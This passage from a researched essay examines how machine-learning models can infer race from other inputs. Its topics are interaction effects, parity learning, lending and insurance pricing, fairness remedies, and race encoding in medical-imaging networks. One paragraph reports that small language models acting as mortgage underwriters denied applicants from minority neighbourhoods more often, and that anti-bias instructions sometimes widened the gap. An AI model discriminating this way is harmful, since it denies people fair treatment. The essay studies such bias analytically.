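For XOR, f₀ is one half, both main effects are zero, and the joint effect accounts for all the variance. For "and", the joint effect accounts for less of it. The boys' school example has this form, because attending the school and graduating before it admitted girls together identify someone as male. If both conditions were fair coin flips, the main effects would account for two thirds of the variance and the joint effect for one third. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, point out that "and" and "or" are both XOR with main effects added.

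Unless interactions are strictly defined, analysts can shift effects between the single inputs and the pair without changing any prediction. Suppose a score contains the product of income and debt, and average income is 5. The product equals 5 × debt + (income − 5) × debt, so much of what looks like an interaction may be an ordinary effect of debt. The ANOVA conditions remove this ambiguity by assigning as much of the effect as possible to the smaller sets of inputs. When Lengerich and colleagues applied these conditions to models trained on several real datasets, some of the resulting effects contradicted those an analyst would have read from the models before.

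The split between main and joint effects depends on who the applicants are. If the XOR rule stays the same but only 10% of applicants apply by phone and only 10% are paid weekly, still independently, then 90% of phone applicants are in group B, compared with 10% of everyone else. Main effects now account for 78% of the variance and the joint effect for 22%, so a reviewer checking single inputs would notice the pattern at once. XOR is perfectly hidden from such a check only when each input is evenly balanced. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) covers the general problem, where an analyst has several plausible distributions of the inputs and gets a different decomposition from each.

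When inputs are dependent, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) notes that effects are only guaranteed to be uncorrelated hierarchically, meaning that a joint effect is uncorrelated with the effects of the smaller sets inside it. The effects of two separate inputs may be correlated, so the variances of the individual effects may not sum to the total variance. The decomposition also requires some conditions on the inputs. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) excludes perfect dependence, for example. If two columns were identical, an effect could be attributed to either one.

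Whether inputs interact also depends on the scale. In the accumulation example, the logarithm of the odds of belonging to group B is a weighted sum of the inputs, with no interaction. On the probability scale, the inputs interact slightly, because probability cannot go above 1 and each input changes it less when the others already point strongly to group B.

### The number of combinations

A lender with 1,000 inputs has 499,500 possible pairs (1,000 × 999/2), about 166 million triples and about 41 billion sets of four. A computer testing 1,000 combinations a second would need about eight minutes for the pairs, almost two days for the triples and well over a year for the sets of four.

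Checking pairs therefore seems feasible if each test takes little compute. It is much harder if each test requires fitting a model, and *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) warns that the number of pairs alone can be a computational problem when there are many inputs. False alarms also add up, since a test that wrongly flags 1% of harmless combinations would flag about 5,000 pairs and more than 1.6 million triples. One popular shortcut is to consider a combination only if each of its inputs matters alone, but this would miss XOR. Other algorithms search for interactions more efficiently, but none can test every combination.

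### When a network would struggle too

The training procedure faces the same enormous set of combinations. The hardest case is parity, which extends XOR to more inputs. For example, someone might belong to group B if an odd number of k particular inputs are yes. If those inputs are independent and each is equally likely to be yes or no, any k − 1 of them reveal nothing about the group, but all k together determine it.

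A network can easily represent parity, for instance as a tree of XORs, but finding the right inputs is hard. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that a wrong guess gives no useful feedback. If the right set has three inputs, a guess that includes only two of them has exactly zero correlation with the group, the same as a guess that includes none. Methods that learn only from noisy averages over many examples, as gradient-based training does, need on the order of nᵏ steps to find k inputs among n.

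The main limit is computation rather than data. Forty error-free examples would normally be enough to identify the right triple among 166 million, since each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a fast method for error-free data, which turns each example into a linear equation modulo 2 and solves the equations to find the relevant inputs. But errors in the labels break this method, and no combination of loan data is likely to match race without error. For noisy parity, *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) gives the best known running time as n to the power ck, with c below 1. That is shorter than the time needed to try every set, but it still grows very quickly with k.

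Many computer scientists believe that no algorithm can do much better, though such beliefs can be wrong. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had supported hundreds of hardness results since 1999. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a refutation in October 2026 and that Anthropic also produced one. However, the limit on methods that learn from noisy averages has been proved without relying on such a conjecture.

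Networks can learn small parities. Barak and colleagues trained many types of network on parities of two to four inputs out of 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable learning rate, each main type succeeded within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials. The error typically stayed near that of random guessing for a long time and then fell abruptly.

Larger combinations are much easier to learn if parts of them are informative too. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) showed in *The staircase property* that networks can build such combinations from simpler ones. In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) compared the product z₁z₂z₃z₄, which is a parity, with the sum z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄, where each input is coded as +1 or −1. A network can learn the sum one input at a time, because z₁ can be detected on its own and makes z₂ easier to find. To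 learn the product, it has to find all four inputs at once.

They conjecture that the number of training steps depends on the largest number of new inputs the network must find at once, and they proved a version for two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs. Ignoring constants, for 1,000 inputs this gives roughly:

| Combination | Training steps |
|---|---|
| Four inputs, found one at a time | 1,000 |
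| Pure pair | 1,000 |
| Pure triple | 1 million |
| Pure set of four | 1 billion |

The worst case for an auditor is therefore also hard for the network to learn. A combination of four inputs that a network can learn quickly tends to be partly detectable in single inputs or pairs, where the auditor may find it. Pure pairs are more concerning, because a network can learn them about as quickly as single inputs, and a check of single inputs will never find them. These results assume independent inputs, so the numbers are only a rough guide for loan data.

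Networks also tend to use the simplest feature that works. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained transformers (the type of network behind current language models) and simpler layered networks on artificial data with parities of different sizes. Transformers handled noise better but struggled to learn the complex parities, while the simpler networks kept improving with more data. The two types also differed in size and training settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture. If the lender's model receives addresses, it may be unlikely to learn an obscure combination of inputs that tracks race equally well, but it might learn that combination after the lender removes the addresses.

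### Evidence from real data

Interactions clearly matter to some extent in ordinary prediction, such as of medical or commercial outcomes, but there is less evidence on how much they matter for predicting protected attributes. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tested versions of a rule-based model on 40 datasets. The mean AUC was 0.848 when the model screened inputs one at a time and 0.907 when it also searched for interactions. Some of that gain may be specific to this kind of model, which can use only a limited number of rules.

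Only a few interactions between inputs seem to be useful for prediction. In *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, Enouen and Liu (2022) restricted a neural network to a small selection of input combinations. The network remained competitive with the best unrestricted models on several large datasets, which suggests that accurate predictions don't usually depend on obscure combinations of many inputs.

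*An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (2017) used a logistic regression and a random forest, which can use interactions between inputs, to predict which defendants would reoffend. Leaving out race did little to reduce the racial gap in either model's predictions. A logistic regression normally just adds up weighted inputs, so complicated interactions were probably not needed to produce the gap. However, one or two strong proxies could have produced it as easily as many weak ones.

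When US regulators check small-business lenders, they estimate each applicant's race by combining evidence from surname and address. Their formula treats the two as independent within each racial group. *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors* documents large errors in these estimates for Black Americans.

A flexible model may also affect racial groups differently without inferring anyone's race. *Predictably Unequal*, a study of US mortgages, found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain from the introduction of machine learning. Such a model could be recovering race from the other inputs, or it could be capturing relationships between those inputs and default that a simpler model misses, so the disparity alone is not evidence of a hidden proxy.

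Accumulation and simple proxies probably account for most of what a lender's data reveal about race, and interactions of two or three inputs probably account for most of the rest. Pure high-order interactions are possible, but they require a balance between inputs that is rare in real data. The lender could check this on its own data by adapting a design from *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019), which fitted boosted decision trees of depth 1, 2 and 3 to 28 datasets. Trees of depth 1 can only add up separate effects, while depths 2 and 3 allow interactions of up to two and three inputs. If the lender trained all three to predict race, the improvement from one depth to the next would indicate how much the interactions add. The lender would need to know the race of some applicants to do this.

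## Why training rewards a model for inferring an attribute it is not given

A network that can compute race from its inputs won't necessarily do so. Training only reduces prediction error, so it pushes the lender's network towards inferring race only if that improves the predictions. Inferring race often does improve them, and a short calculation shows when.

### The inference inside the best prediction

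Let Y be 1 if a borrower defaults, meaning fails to repay, and 0 otherwise. Let x stand for all the inputs and z for race, which the model does not receive. Suppose that a share p of the borrowers with identical inputs default, and that the model gives each of them a score of s. Their average squared error is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)

The score does not affect the second term, so the error is smallest when s equals p. Log loss, the other usual measure of error for yes-or-no outcomes, is also smallest at this score. The best score is therefore E[Y|x], the average outcome among people with inputs x.

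Those people may belong to several racial groups. Their overall default rate is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by each group's share:

E[Y|x] = Σ E[Y|x, z] · P(z|x)

The sum runs over the groups. E[Y|x, z] is the default rate of group z among people with inputs x, and P(z|x) is the probability that someone with those inputs belongs to group z. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) uses this identity to explain how an insurer can discriminate indirectly while ignoring a protected attribute. The premium depends on P(z|x) even though the pricing model never receives z.

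Suppose that 10% of group A and 20% of group B default, whatever their inputs. A quarter of applicants have inputs that suggest group B with a probability of 0.9, and the rest have inputs that suggest it with a probability of 0.1, so 30% of all applicants belong to B. The best scores are

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 20% = 19% for people who look like members of B

0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11% for everyone else

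The inputs here help predict default only because they help predict race. A model that ignored them and gave everyone the overall default rate of 13% would have a mean squared error of 0.1131. Scores of 19% and 11% reduce it to 0.1119, and a model given everyone's race would reach 0.1110. Inferring race from the inputs therefore achieves more than half of the reduction in error that being given race would. It lowers the error by only about 1%, but training rewards even small improvements if there are enough past loans to distinguish them from noise.

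The inference is wrong for some people. A member of A whose inputs suggest B gets a score of 19%, although only 10% of A's members default. On average, the model scores members of B at 17% and members of A at about 11%, so it underestimates B's risk and overestimates A's.

The identity holds for any attribute, including ones that nobody has recorded, so it does not prove that a network computes P(z|x) as a separate quantity. The network might instead learn only that people with certain inputs default more often, and give applicants the same scores without any hidden unit that tracks race.

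### When there is nothing to gain

The incentive to infer race disappears if race does not help predict default once the inputs are known. E[Y|x, z] is then the same for every group, so the weights P(z|x) make no difference because they add up to 1. The incentive also disappears if the inputs contain no information about race, since P(z|x) is then the same for everyone.

Collecting more data can make proxy discrimination more or less likely. Prince and Schwarcz expect it to become a greater challenge as AI gets smarter and datasets get bigger. More inputs do generally make race easier to infer, but they may also measure the causes of default more directly, which leaves less for race to predict. Weerts and colleagues give the example of car insurance. Women tend to drive more safely than men, so a model without a good measure of driving behaviour might use part-time work as a proxy for sex.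 An insurer that recorded how each customer drives would have less to gain from the proxy.

The choice of outcome also matters. If the lender trained its model to predict which applicants past loan officers had approved, rather than who repaid, race would help predict the outcome wherever those officers had discriminated. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes a study by Hassani in which models trained on past mortgage decisions showed more racial bias than the decisions themselves. The identity explains why a model would reproduce the bias, and a cut-off may explain why the bias would grow. If officers approved 55% of one group and 45% of another among otherwise identical applicants, a model that inferred applicants' groups and approved everyone with a predicted chance of approval above 50% would accept all of the first group and none of the second.

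A gap between groups' average scores can also come from legitimate inputs alone. Suppose that 5% of people with high incomes and 20% of people with low incomes default, regardless of race, and that 80% of group A and 50% of group B have high incomes. A model that uses only income gives A an average score of 8% and B an average of 12.5%. Race plays no part in these scores, because it predicts nothing once income is known. The gap remains among people who defaulted, whose average scores are 12.5% in A and 17% in B.

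Lindholm and colleagues make this objection to three popular tests of group fairness. The first requires prices to be unrelated to the protected attribute. The second requires the same, but only among people with the same claims. The third requires claims to be unrelated to the attribute among people who pay the same price. In an artificial portfolio where the attribute carries no extra information about claims, the most accurate price fails all three tests. Under the first test, one insurer would have to stop using its only useful predictor of average claims because that predictor had a correlation of 0.1 with the attribute among its customers. A competitor could keep using it if the predictor and the attribute were uncorrelated among its own customers.

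The income model does pass the third test, because people either default or do not, and those with the same score default equally often in both groups. The model that inferred race fails it, because 10% of A and 20% of B default among people with a score of 19%. However, a model that inferred race perfectly would also pass, because everyone with a score of 20% would belong to B, so passing does not rule out inference. Equal average scores would not rule it out either. If members of B had lower incomes but defaulted less often than members of A with the same income, inferring race could cancel out the gap in average scores due to income.

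### Averaging over the groups

One remedy is to keep each group's default rate but stop guessing who belongs to which group. In place of P(z|x), the lender would use P(z), the group's share of all applicants:

score = Σ E[Y|x, z] · P(z)

In the first example, everyone gets 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 13%. The inputs no longer affect the score, which is the right result because they were useful only for guessing race.

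In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed such a method for inputs, such as ZIP codes, that correlate with race but might also be useful in their own right. They illustrated it with data from a US programme that profiles unemployed workers. In *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) defined the insurance version, the discrimination-free price. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) notes that this price equals the ordinary price that ignores the protected attribute if the attribute carries no extra information about claims.

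The main advantage Pope and Sydnor claim for their method is that it preserves more accuracy than banning contentious inputs. To see why, suppose that the people who look like members of B all live in one ZIP code, where a large employer has closed, and that living there raises the default rate by 5 percentage points in both groups.

| | Score in that ZIP code | Score elsewhere | Added squared error |
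|---|---|---|---|
| Model without race | 24% | 11% | 0 |
| Averaging over the groups | 18% | 13% | 0.0012 |
| Removing the ZIP code | 14.25% | 14.25% | 0.0032 |

Averaging preserves the 5-point difference due to the closure and removes the 8 points due to race. Removing the ZIP code loses both.

In a linear model, this means including race when fitting the weights and then entering the same value for everyone when computing scores. Including race lowers the weight on the ZIP code from 13 points to 5, because the race term now accounts for the other 8. Economists call those 8 points omitted-variable bias. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) finds the same logic in draft insurance rules that Colorado published in 2023, and in the Federal Trade Commission's 2007 investigation of whether credit-based insurance scores acted as proxies for race and neighbourhood income. A falling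 weight does not always reveal which input is the proxy, as Tschantz's example of two identical inputs shows.

The weights given to the groups are a choice. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) treats them as separate from the model of claims. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, propose two related methods for predicting the behaviour of criminal defendants, one of which they call "minorities-as-whites". If the lender in the first example treated everyone as a member of A, all scores would be 10%, and the lender would underestimate its total losses. Using population shares as weights keeps the average score at the true 13%, but a match with the true average is not guaranteed when the effect of race differs between, say, rich and poor applicants.

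Fitting the model requires knowing the race of past borrowers, which is a serious obstacle for a lender that is not allowed to ask. The 2025 work on privatized attributes adapts the method to group labels that have been altered to protect customers' privacy. Another question is whether the law allows a model to learn from race if it ignores each applicant's own race when scoring them. Yang and Dobbie argue that their versions respect the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because nobody gets a different prediction for belonging to a racial group. Chicago Policy Review notes that no law explicitly prohibits race as an input to such models, but people commonly regard its use as unconstitutional.

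Averaging also makes the scores less accurate for recognisable sets of people. In the ZIP code example, people with a score of 18% default at a rate of 24%, and people with a score of 13% default at a rate of 11%. A competitor that used the more accurate model could offer better terms to the people outside the ZIP code, which would leave the lender with more of the borrowers whose risk it underestimates. Lindholm and colleagues list this kind of adverse selection among the problems that need further study.

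An insurer may want to know how much of a price comes from inference before deciding whether removing it is worth these costs. *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2026) presents a measure for this purpose. According to Burning Cost (2026), a blog on insurance pricing, the measure is zero if and only if a model avoids proxy discrimination, a property that no earlier method had. It should therefore be zero for the income model, despite the gap between groups, and above zero for the model that inferred race in the first example, whereas a check on the gap alone cannot tell the two models apart.

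*Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) computes premiums under a probability distribution altered so that the premiums do not respond to changes in the protected attributes. In its numerical example, ordinary premiums responded most to these changes, and versions with weaker constraints still responded somewhat.

### More flexible models and racial gaps

The racial disparity in *Predictably Unequal*, the mortgage study mentioned earlier, could have come from better inference of race or from better use of legitimate inputs. The latter can widen a gap by itself. Suppose that equal numbers of borrowers have low, medium and high debts, and that 5%, 5% and 20% of them default, regardless of race. A straight line fitted to these rates predicts 2.5%, 10% and 17.5%. A flexible model predicts all three rates correctly, so it assigns more risk to people with high debts and less to those with medium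 debts than the straight line does. Switching to the flexible model would therefore raise the average predicted risk of a racial group with unusually many high debts relative to one with mostly medium debts, although neither model had inferred anyone's race.

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, who conducted the mortgage study, called these two mechanisms triangulation and flexibility. Using data from 2009 to 2013, they found that switching from traditional to machine-learning predictions of default increased disparities in credit outcomes both between and within racial groups. According to the summary in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), the main cause was flexibility rather than any input resembling a protected attribute. If so, most of the increase would remain even if a lender could stop its model from inferring race.

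An analyst can separate the two mechanisms by including race as an input to both the simple and the flexible model. Neither model then has to infer race, so any remaining difference in their predictions must come from how they use the information.

In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) also found larger gaps with more flexible models. The comparison used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, and none of the models received sensitive attributes. The disparate-impact ratio is the rate of favourable decisions in a disadvantaged group divided by the rate in the comparison group, so a ratio of 1 means the rates are equal.

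| Model | AUC | Disparate-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Adversarial debiasing penalises a model when a second model can predict the protected attribute from the first model's output. Alcarva obtained a higher AUC and a much smaller disparity with this penalty than with logistic regression, so greater accuracy did not have to come with a larger disparity. The figures do not show how much of the original disparity came from inferring the attribute, because the disadvantaged group was defined partly by socioeconomic status and would probably also differ in income and other legitimate inputs.

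Comparisons between models also leave out the human decisions that a model might replace. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* cites a 2022 study by Bartlett and colleagues, in which algorithmic mortgage lenders charged Black and Latino borrowers higher rates than other borrowers, but the gap was smaller than at traditional lenders.

The closest evidence for the imaginary lender comes from *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), in which Coots, Bartlett and colleagues studied 79,251 personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019. They had all the inputs to the platform's risk model but not its scores, so they trained their own model on the same inputs. It underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. The platform's interest rates followed the same pattern. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white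 borrowers, and women less often than men.

Race therefore still helped to predict default after the model had used the platform's inputs, and this is when training rewards a model for inferring race. Coots and colleagues could not identify the cause, but they suggest that borrowers with similar finances may differ in how much help they can get from family and friends. Adding estimates of race and sex corrected the errors but raised the AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667. Training therefore seems to have offered little further reward for inferring these attributes better, although the estimates came from names and accurate data might have improved the predictions more.

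Their results also show a conflict between charging equal prices for equal risk and keeping race from influencing prices. Using race would have made the predictions accurate for each group, but it would have cut approvals of Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised Black borrowers' average interest rate by 0.8 points. Coots and colleagues consider such a model illegal under current lending law. Averaging over the groups would probably have made the model underestimate Black borrowers' risk even more, because it would have removed whatever the model had already inferred about race.

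Some racial gaps in automated lending do not come from training a model to predict repayment. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested four small open language models as mortgage underwriters. Developers train such models mainly to predict text and follow instructions. Three of the models denied applications from minority neighbourhoods significantly more often than financially identical ones from white neighbourhoods, by up to 20.6 percentage points. Instructions to avoid bias did not reliably reduce the gaps and sometimes increased them.

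## What trained deep networks have been found to encode

How much the lender's network could infer about race depends on how much information about race its inputs contain, and people may be poor judges of that. The best evidence comes from medical images. Hospitals often record patients' race, so researchers can check a network's predictions against those records. Radiologists had widely assumed that they could not tell a patient's race from an X-ray or a scan.

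### Race in X-rays and scans

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They mainly used three collections of roughly 225,000 chest X-rays each: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford and one from Emory University in Atlanta. On new patients from the same collection, the networks identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99. Networks trained on one collection and tested on another still reached 0.96 to 0.98, which makes it unlikely that they relied on a quirk of one hospital's equipment. The AUC for chest CT scans was 0.96, but 0.87 and 0.90 on scans from elsewhere. For mammograms it was 0.81.

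Gichoya and colleagues then tested possible explanations by predicting race from each one without the image:

| Information | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | at most 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.65 |
| Chest X-ray | above 0.95 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |

They also tested groups of similar patients. The AUC from X-rays was still between 0.92 and 0.99 among people of similar body-mass index, and between 0.91 and 0.95 among people whose X-rays showed no disease. Because Black patients have denser bones on average, another test removed the brightest parts of each image, where bone appears. The AUC for Black patients was still around 0.95, although some bone may have remained in the images. However, the AUC fell to 0.75 when the training data had the same mix of diseases in each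 racial group, perhaps partly because balancing the groups left fewer images to learn from.

Ruling out explanations one at a time cannot rule out their combined effect. In the earlier arithmetic, 100 independent inputs with an AUC of 0.56 each, about as informative as body-mass index here, reached 0.92 when combined. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of features could be partly responsible. But the factors they measured reached an AUC of only 0.65 together, so most of the information must come from something they did not measure.

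Those clues do not seem to be confined to one part of the image. With most images, one ninth of the picture gave almost the same accuracy as all of it, and deleting any single ninth made little difference. Networks did better with the area outside the lungs than with the lungs alone, but best with both. Shrinking the images to 160 × 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and networks did better than chance even with images of 4 × 4 pixels. Adding noise reduced the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring reduced it to between 0.64 and 0.72.

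One test used a high-pass filter, which removes broad shapes and keeps fine texture. Networks could still predict race well from filtered images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays. Networks could also predict race from images put through a low-pass filter, which keeps broad shapes and removes fine texture, until the images were badly degraded. As with the online histories that Dwork and colleagues described, deleting any single item would not remove the information about race.

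### Confounders and camera settings

A network that appears to recognise race may be detecting something else that differs between racial groups in the data. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, found evidence of this in 433,469 echocardiograms (ultrasound videos of the heart) from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles and 99,909 from Stanford. A network trained at Stanford identified sex with an AUC of 0.93, but racial groups with AUCs of only 0.71 to 0.74. On the Cedars-Sinai videos, its AUCs for race fell to between 0.63 and 0.71. Networks trained at Cedars-Sinai on the same view of the heart reached only 0.54 to 0.60 for race.

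They then varied the share of men in each racial group in the training data. When white and non-white patients included equal shares of men, the AUC for race was 0.57. The AUC rose as they made more of the white patients men and more of the non-white patients women. When every white patient was a man and every non-white patient was a woman, it came close to 0.84, the AUC for recognising sex. A network can score well on such data by recognising sex, without learning anything about race. Age had a similar effect. Changing the racial mix barely affected how well networks predicted sex or age.

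Known differences between patients explain much of the echocardiogram results. Patients' recorded illnesses alone distinguished white from non-white patients with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as the Cedars-Sinai videos did. This explanation is less convincing for chest X-rays, where the known factors reached an AUC of 0.65 and the images more than 0.95. Duffy and colleagues say that their findings may not apply to other kinds of image.

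How a hospital takes an X-ray may also help a network detect race. The beam can pass through the chest from front to back, which is usual for patients too ill to stand, or from back to front. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite a 2024 study by Lotter as evidence that such technical settings contribute substantially to race detection. But the beam's direction is a weak predictor by itself. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) reports that 75.9% of white patients' X-rays and 68.9% of Black patients' were taken from front to back. Predicting which of the two groups a patient belonged to from direction alone would give an AUC of just 0.535. Direction would have to combine with other settings, or change how other clues appear, to have a large effect.

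*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* also describes a way to see which image features a race classifier responds to. A second network produced versions of X-rays with one feature made stronger or weaker, and experts described the change. More conspicuous bones, lower collarbones and smaller upper lungs all raised the predicted probability that a patient was Black. The experts warned that these differences might reflect confounding and unequal access to diagnosis. Bone is evidently only one of several clues, which would explain why Gichoya and colleagues could remove most of it with little effect.

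Gichoya and colleagues could not predict race from the average brightness of different tissues in medical images. But Sutariya and Petersen report that Burns and colleagues later identified race from a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey, without using the pixels' positions. An auditor who checked only average brightness would have missed the information about race in those counts.

### Attributes learned without being useful

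All these networks were trained to predict race. The lender's network was not, so the more relevant question is whether a network encodes attributes it was not trained to predict. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the attribute from the network's representation while the network is left unchanged. If the probe does better than chance, the representation contains information about the attribute, though the network's output may not depend on it.

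Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, called it overlearning when a network learns to recognise attributes that are neither part of its task nor correlated with the answer. One of their networks classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. Race had almost no association with gender in the data. A probe on the network's last hidden layer nevertheless identified a person's racial group 62% of the time, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common group.

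They then tried to remove the information by two kinds of censoring. One was adversarial training, which resembles the adversarial debiasing described earlier but acts on the representation instead of the output. The other method penalises an estimate of the mutual information between the representation and the attribute. The table gives the percentage of people, places or authors that the probe classified correctly:

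| Network's task | Attribute | Guessing | No censoring | Adversarial training | Mutual-information penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face | Race | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Health risk from medical records | Age band | 16.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 26.6 |
| Indoor or outdoor photograph | Type of scene | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 2.3 |
| Age of a tweet's author | Author's identity | 6.9 | 38.5 | 34.3 | Not tested |

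Adversarial training removed a little under half of the probe's advantage over guessing when it predicted race, and barely reduced the gender classifier's accuracy. Song and Shmatikov undid much of this protection by training another network to convert the censored representation into something like an uncensored one, which brought the accuracy for race back up to 59%. Censoring did more harm to the network that estimated ages from tweets, cutting its accuracy from 76% to 58%, while the probe remained nearly as good at identifying the author.

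They concluded that censoring cannot prevent overlearning except by destroying a model's accuracy. But in their own results for photographs, the mutual-information penalty left the probe barely better than guessing and lowered main-task accuracy by less than two percentage points, and the attempt to undo the censoring recovered very little. The conclusion may therefore hold only for some attributes and tasks.

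Networks can also encode an attribute that does not vary in their training data. Song and Shmatikov trained each gender classifier on faces of only one race, then tested it on faces of four. A probe identified race with an accuracy of 61% or 62%, whichever race was used for training, almost as well as when the training data included all four. Censoring could not have removed race from these networks, because it requires training examples that differ in the attribute to be removed.

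Song and Shmatikov suggest that networks learn general features useful for many tasks. The early layers of their gender classifiers resembled those of networks trained to predict race, and the resemblance appeared very early in training. On this view, a network encodes race because the detailed facial features it learns are also enough to predict race.

Of these examples, the medical records network is the most similar to the lender's. Its inputs were 112 yes-or-no facts about each patient, excluding age, and it had two modest hidden layers. The probe predicted the correct age band about twice as often as guessing would. A network can't create information that its inputs lack, so the 112 facts must have contained some information about age, and the network retained at least part of it. The previous section's calculation shows when inferring race benefits a network, but its representation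 may retain information about race even when inferring it has no benefit.

### Medical foundation models

Since 2025, several teams have measured encoding in foundation models, which are large networks that developers train on broad data and others then adapt to particular tasks. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran 230,697 X-rays from the Boston collection through six such models. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models trained to match X-rays with their written reports. The newest of these studies, *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026), examined three models on CheXpert. Sutariya and Petersen instead probed an ordinary network that they had trained to diagnose diseases.

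| Networks | Source | AUC for race | AUC for sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to predict race | Gichoya and colleagues | 0.97–0.99 | – |
| Six general and medical models | Kim and colleagues | 0.71–0.90 | 0.94 on average |
| Three general and medical models | Askari and Golnari | 0.68–0.78 | 0.89–1.00 |
| Six image-and-report models | Sourget and colleagues | 0.67–0.80 | 0.86–0.97 |
| Trained to diagnose diseases | Sutariya and Petersen | 0.64 | – |

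The rows are only roughly comparable. For instance, Kim and colleagues distinguished only between Black and white patients, whereas Sutariya and Petersen used four groups. Still, networks trained for other purposes clearly retain much less information about race than an X-ray contains. Sutariya and Petersen's network had the lowest figure, perhaps because the researchers had already taken several precautions known to reduce bias. Cropping the images to the lungs made no difference for Boston patients but lowered the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 for Stanford patients, with almost no loss in diagnostic accuracy.

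A model can encode race without medical training. Four of the six models in Kim and colleagues' study had learned only from everyday images, and all six reached at least 0.71. Among the three models that Askari and Golnari tested, the general-purpose DINOv2 encoded race with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for BiomedCLIP, which had learned from biomedical images and captions. Sutariya and Petersen mention a similar finding by Glocker and colleagues, whose disease classifiers encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs. A detailed general description of an image seems to be enough to encode race, which makes it harder to say that a diagnostic network has "learned" race, since it may have kept what such a description already contained.

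The measured strength of an encoding depends on the probe. In MedCLIP, one of the models Sourget and colleagues studied, a linear probe predicted sex with an AUC of 0.59, while a probe with one hidden layer reached 0.94. In another, Biovil, the linear probe did worse than guessing on race, at 0.45, while the more flexible probe reached 0.70. The XOR example showed how a linear probe can miss what a more flexible one detects. Two-dimensional plots of the representations, a common way to look for such patterns, did not visibly separate patients by race, sex or age in any of the models. A lender that relied on such a plot or a linear probe could wrongly conclude that its network did not encode applicants' race.

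Nonlinear classifiers can still recover an attribute after it has been erased from a representation to stop linear classifiers from predicting it. Askari and Golnari applied this kind of concept erasure to RAD-DINO, a model specialised for radiology. It reduced a linear probe's AUC for sex from 0.998 to 0.683, but a probe with a hidden layer still reached 0.994.

Similar findings exist for other kinds of scan:

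- **Mammograms.** A network trained to predict race reached an AUC of 0.951 in *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*. Networks first trained to measure breast density, and then adapted to predict race, reached 0.79 to 0.83. It made no substantial difference whether their original training had included patients of different races, which fits Song and Shmatikov's result with faces.
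- **Brain scans.** Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, trained networks to predict race and sex from MRI scans in three datasets. They report F1 scores, which combine how many members of a group a model finds with how often it is right when it names that group. These were 0.77 to 0.93 for Black participants, but each test set contained only 17 to 39 of them.
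- **Hand-designed measurements.** *An Investigation into Race Bias in Random Forest Models* found information about race in measurements that specialists had defined for breast MRI scans. An older kind of model can therefore receive such information without any deep network to extract it.

### Encoding and privacy

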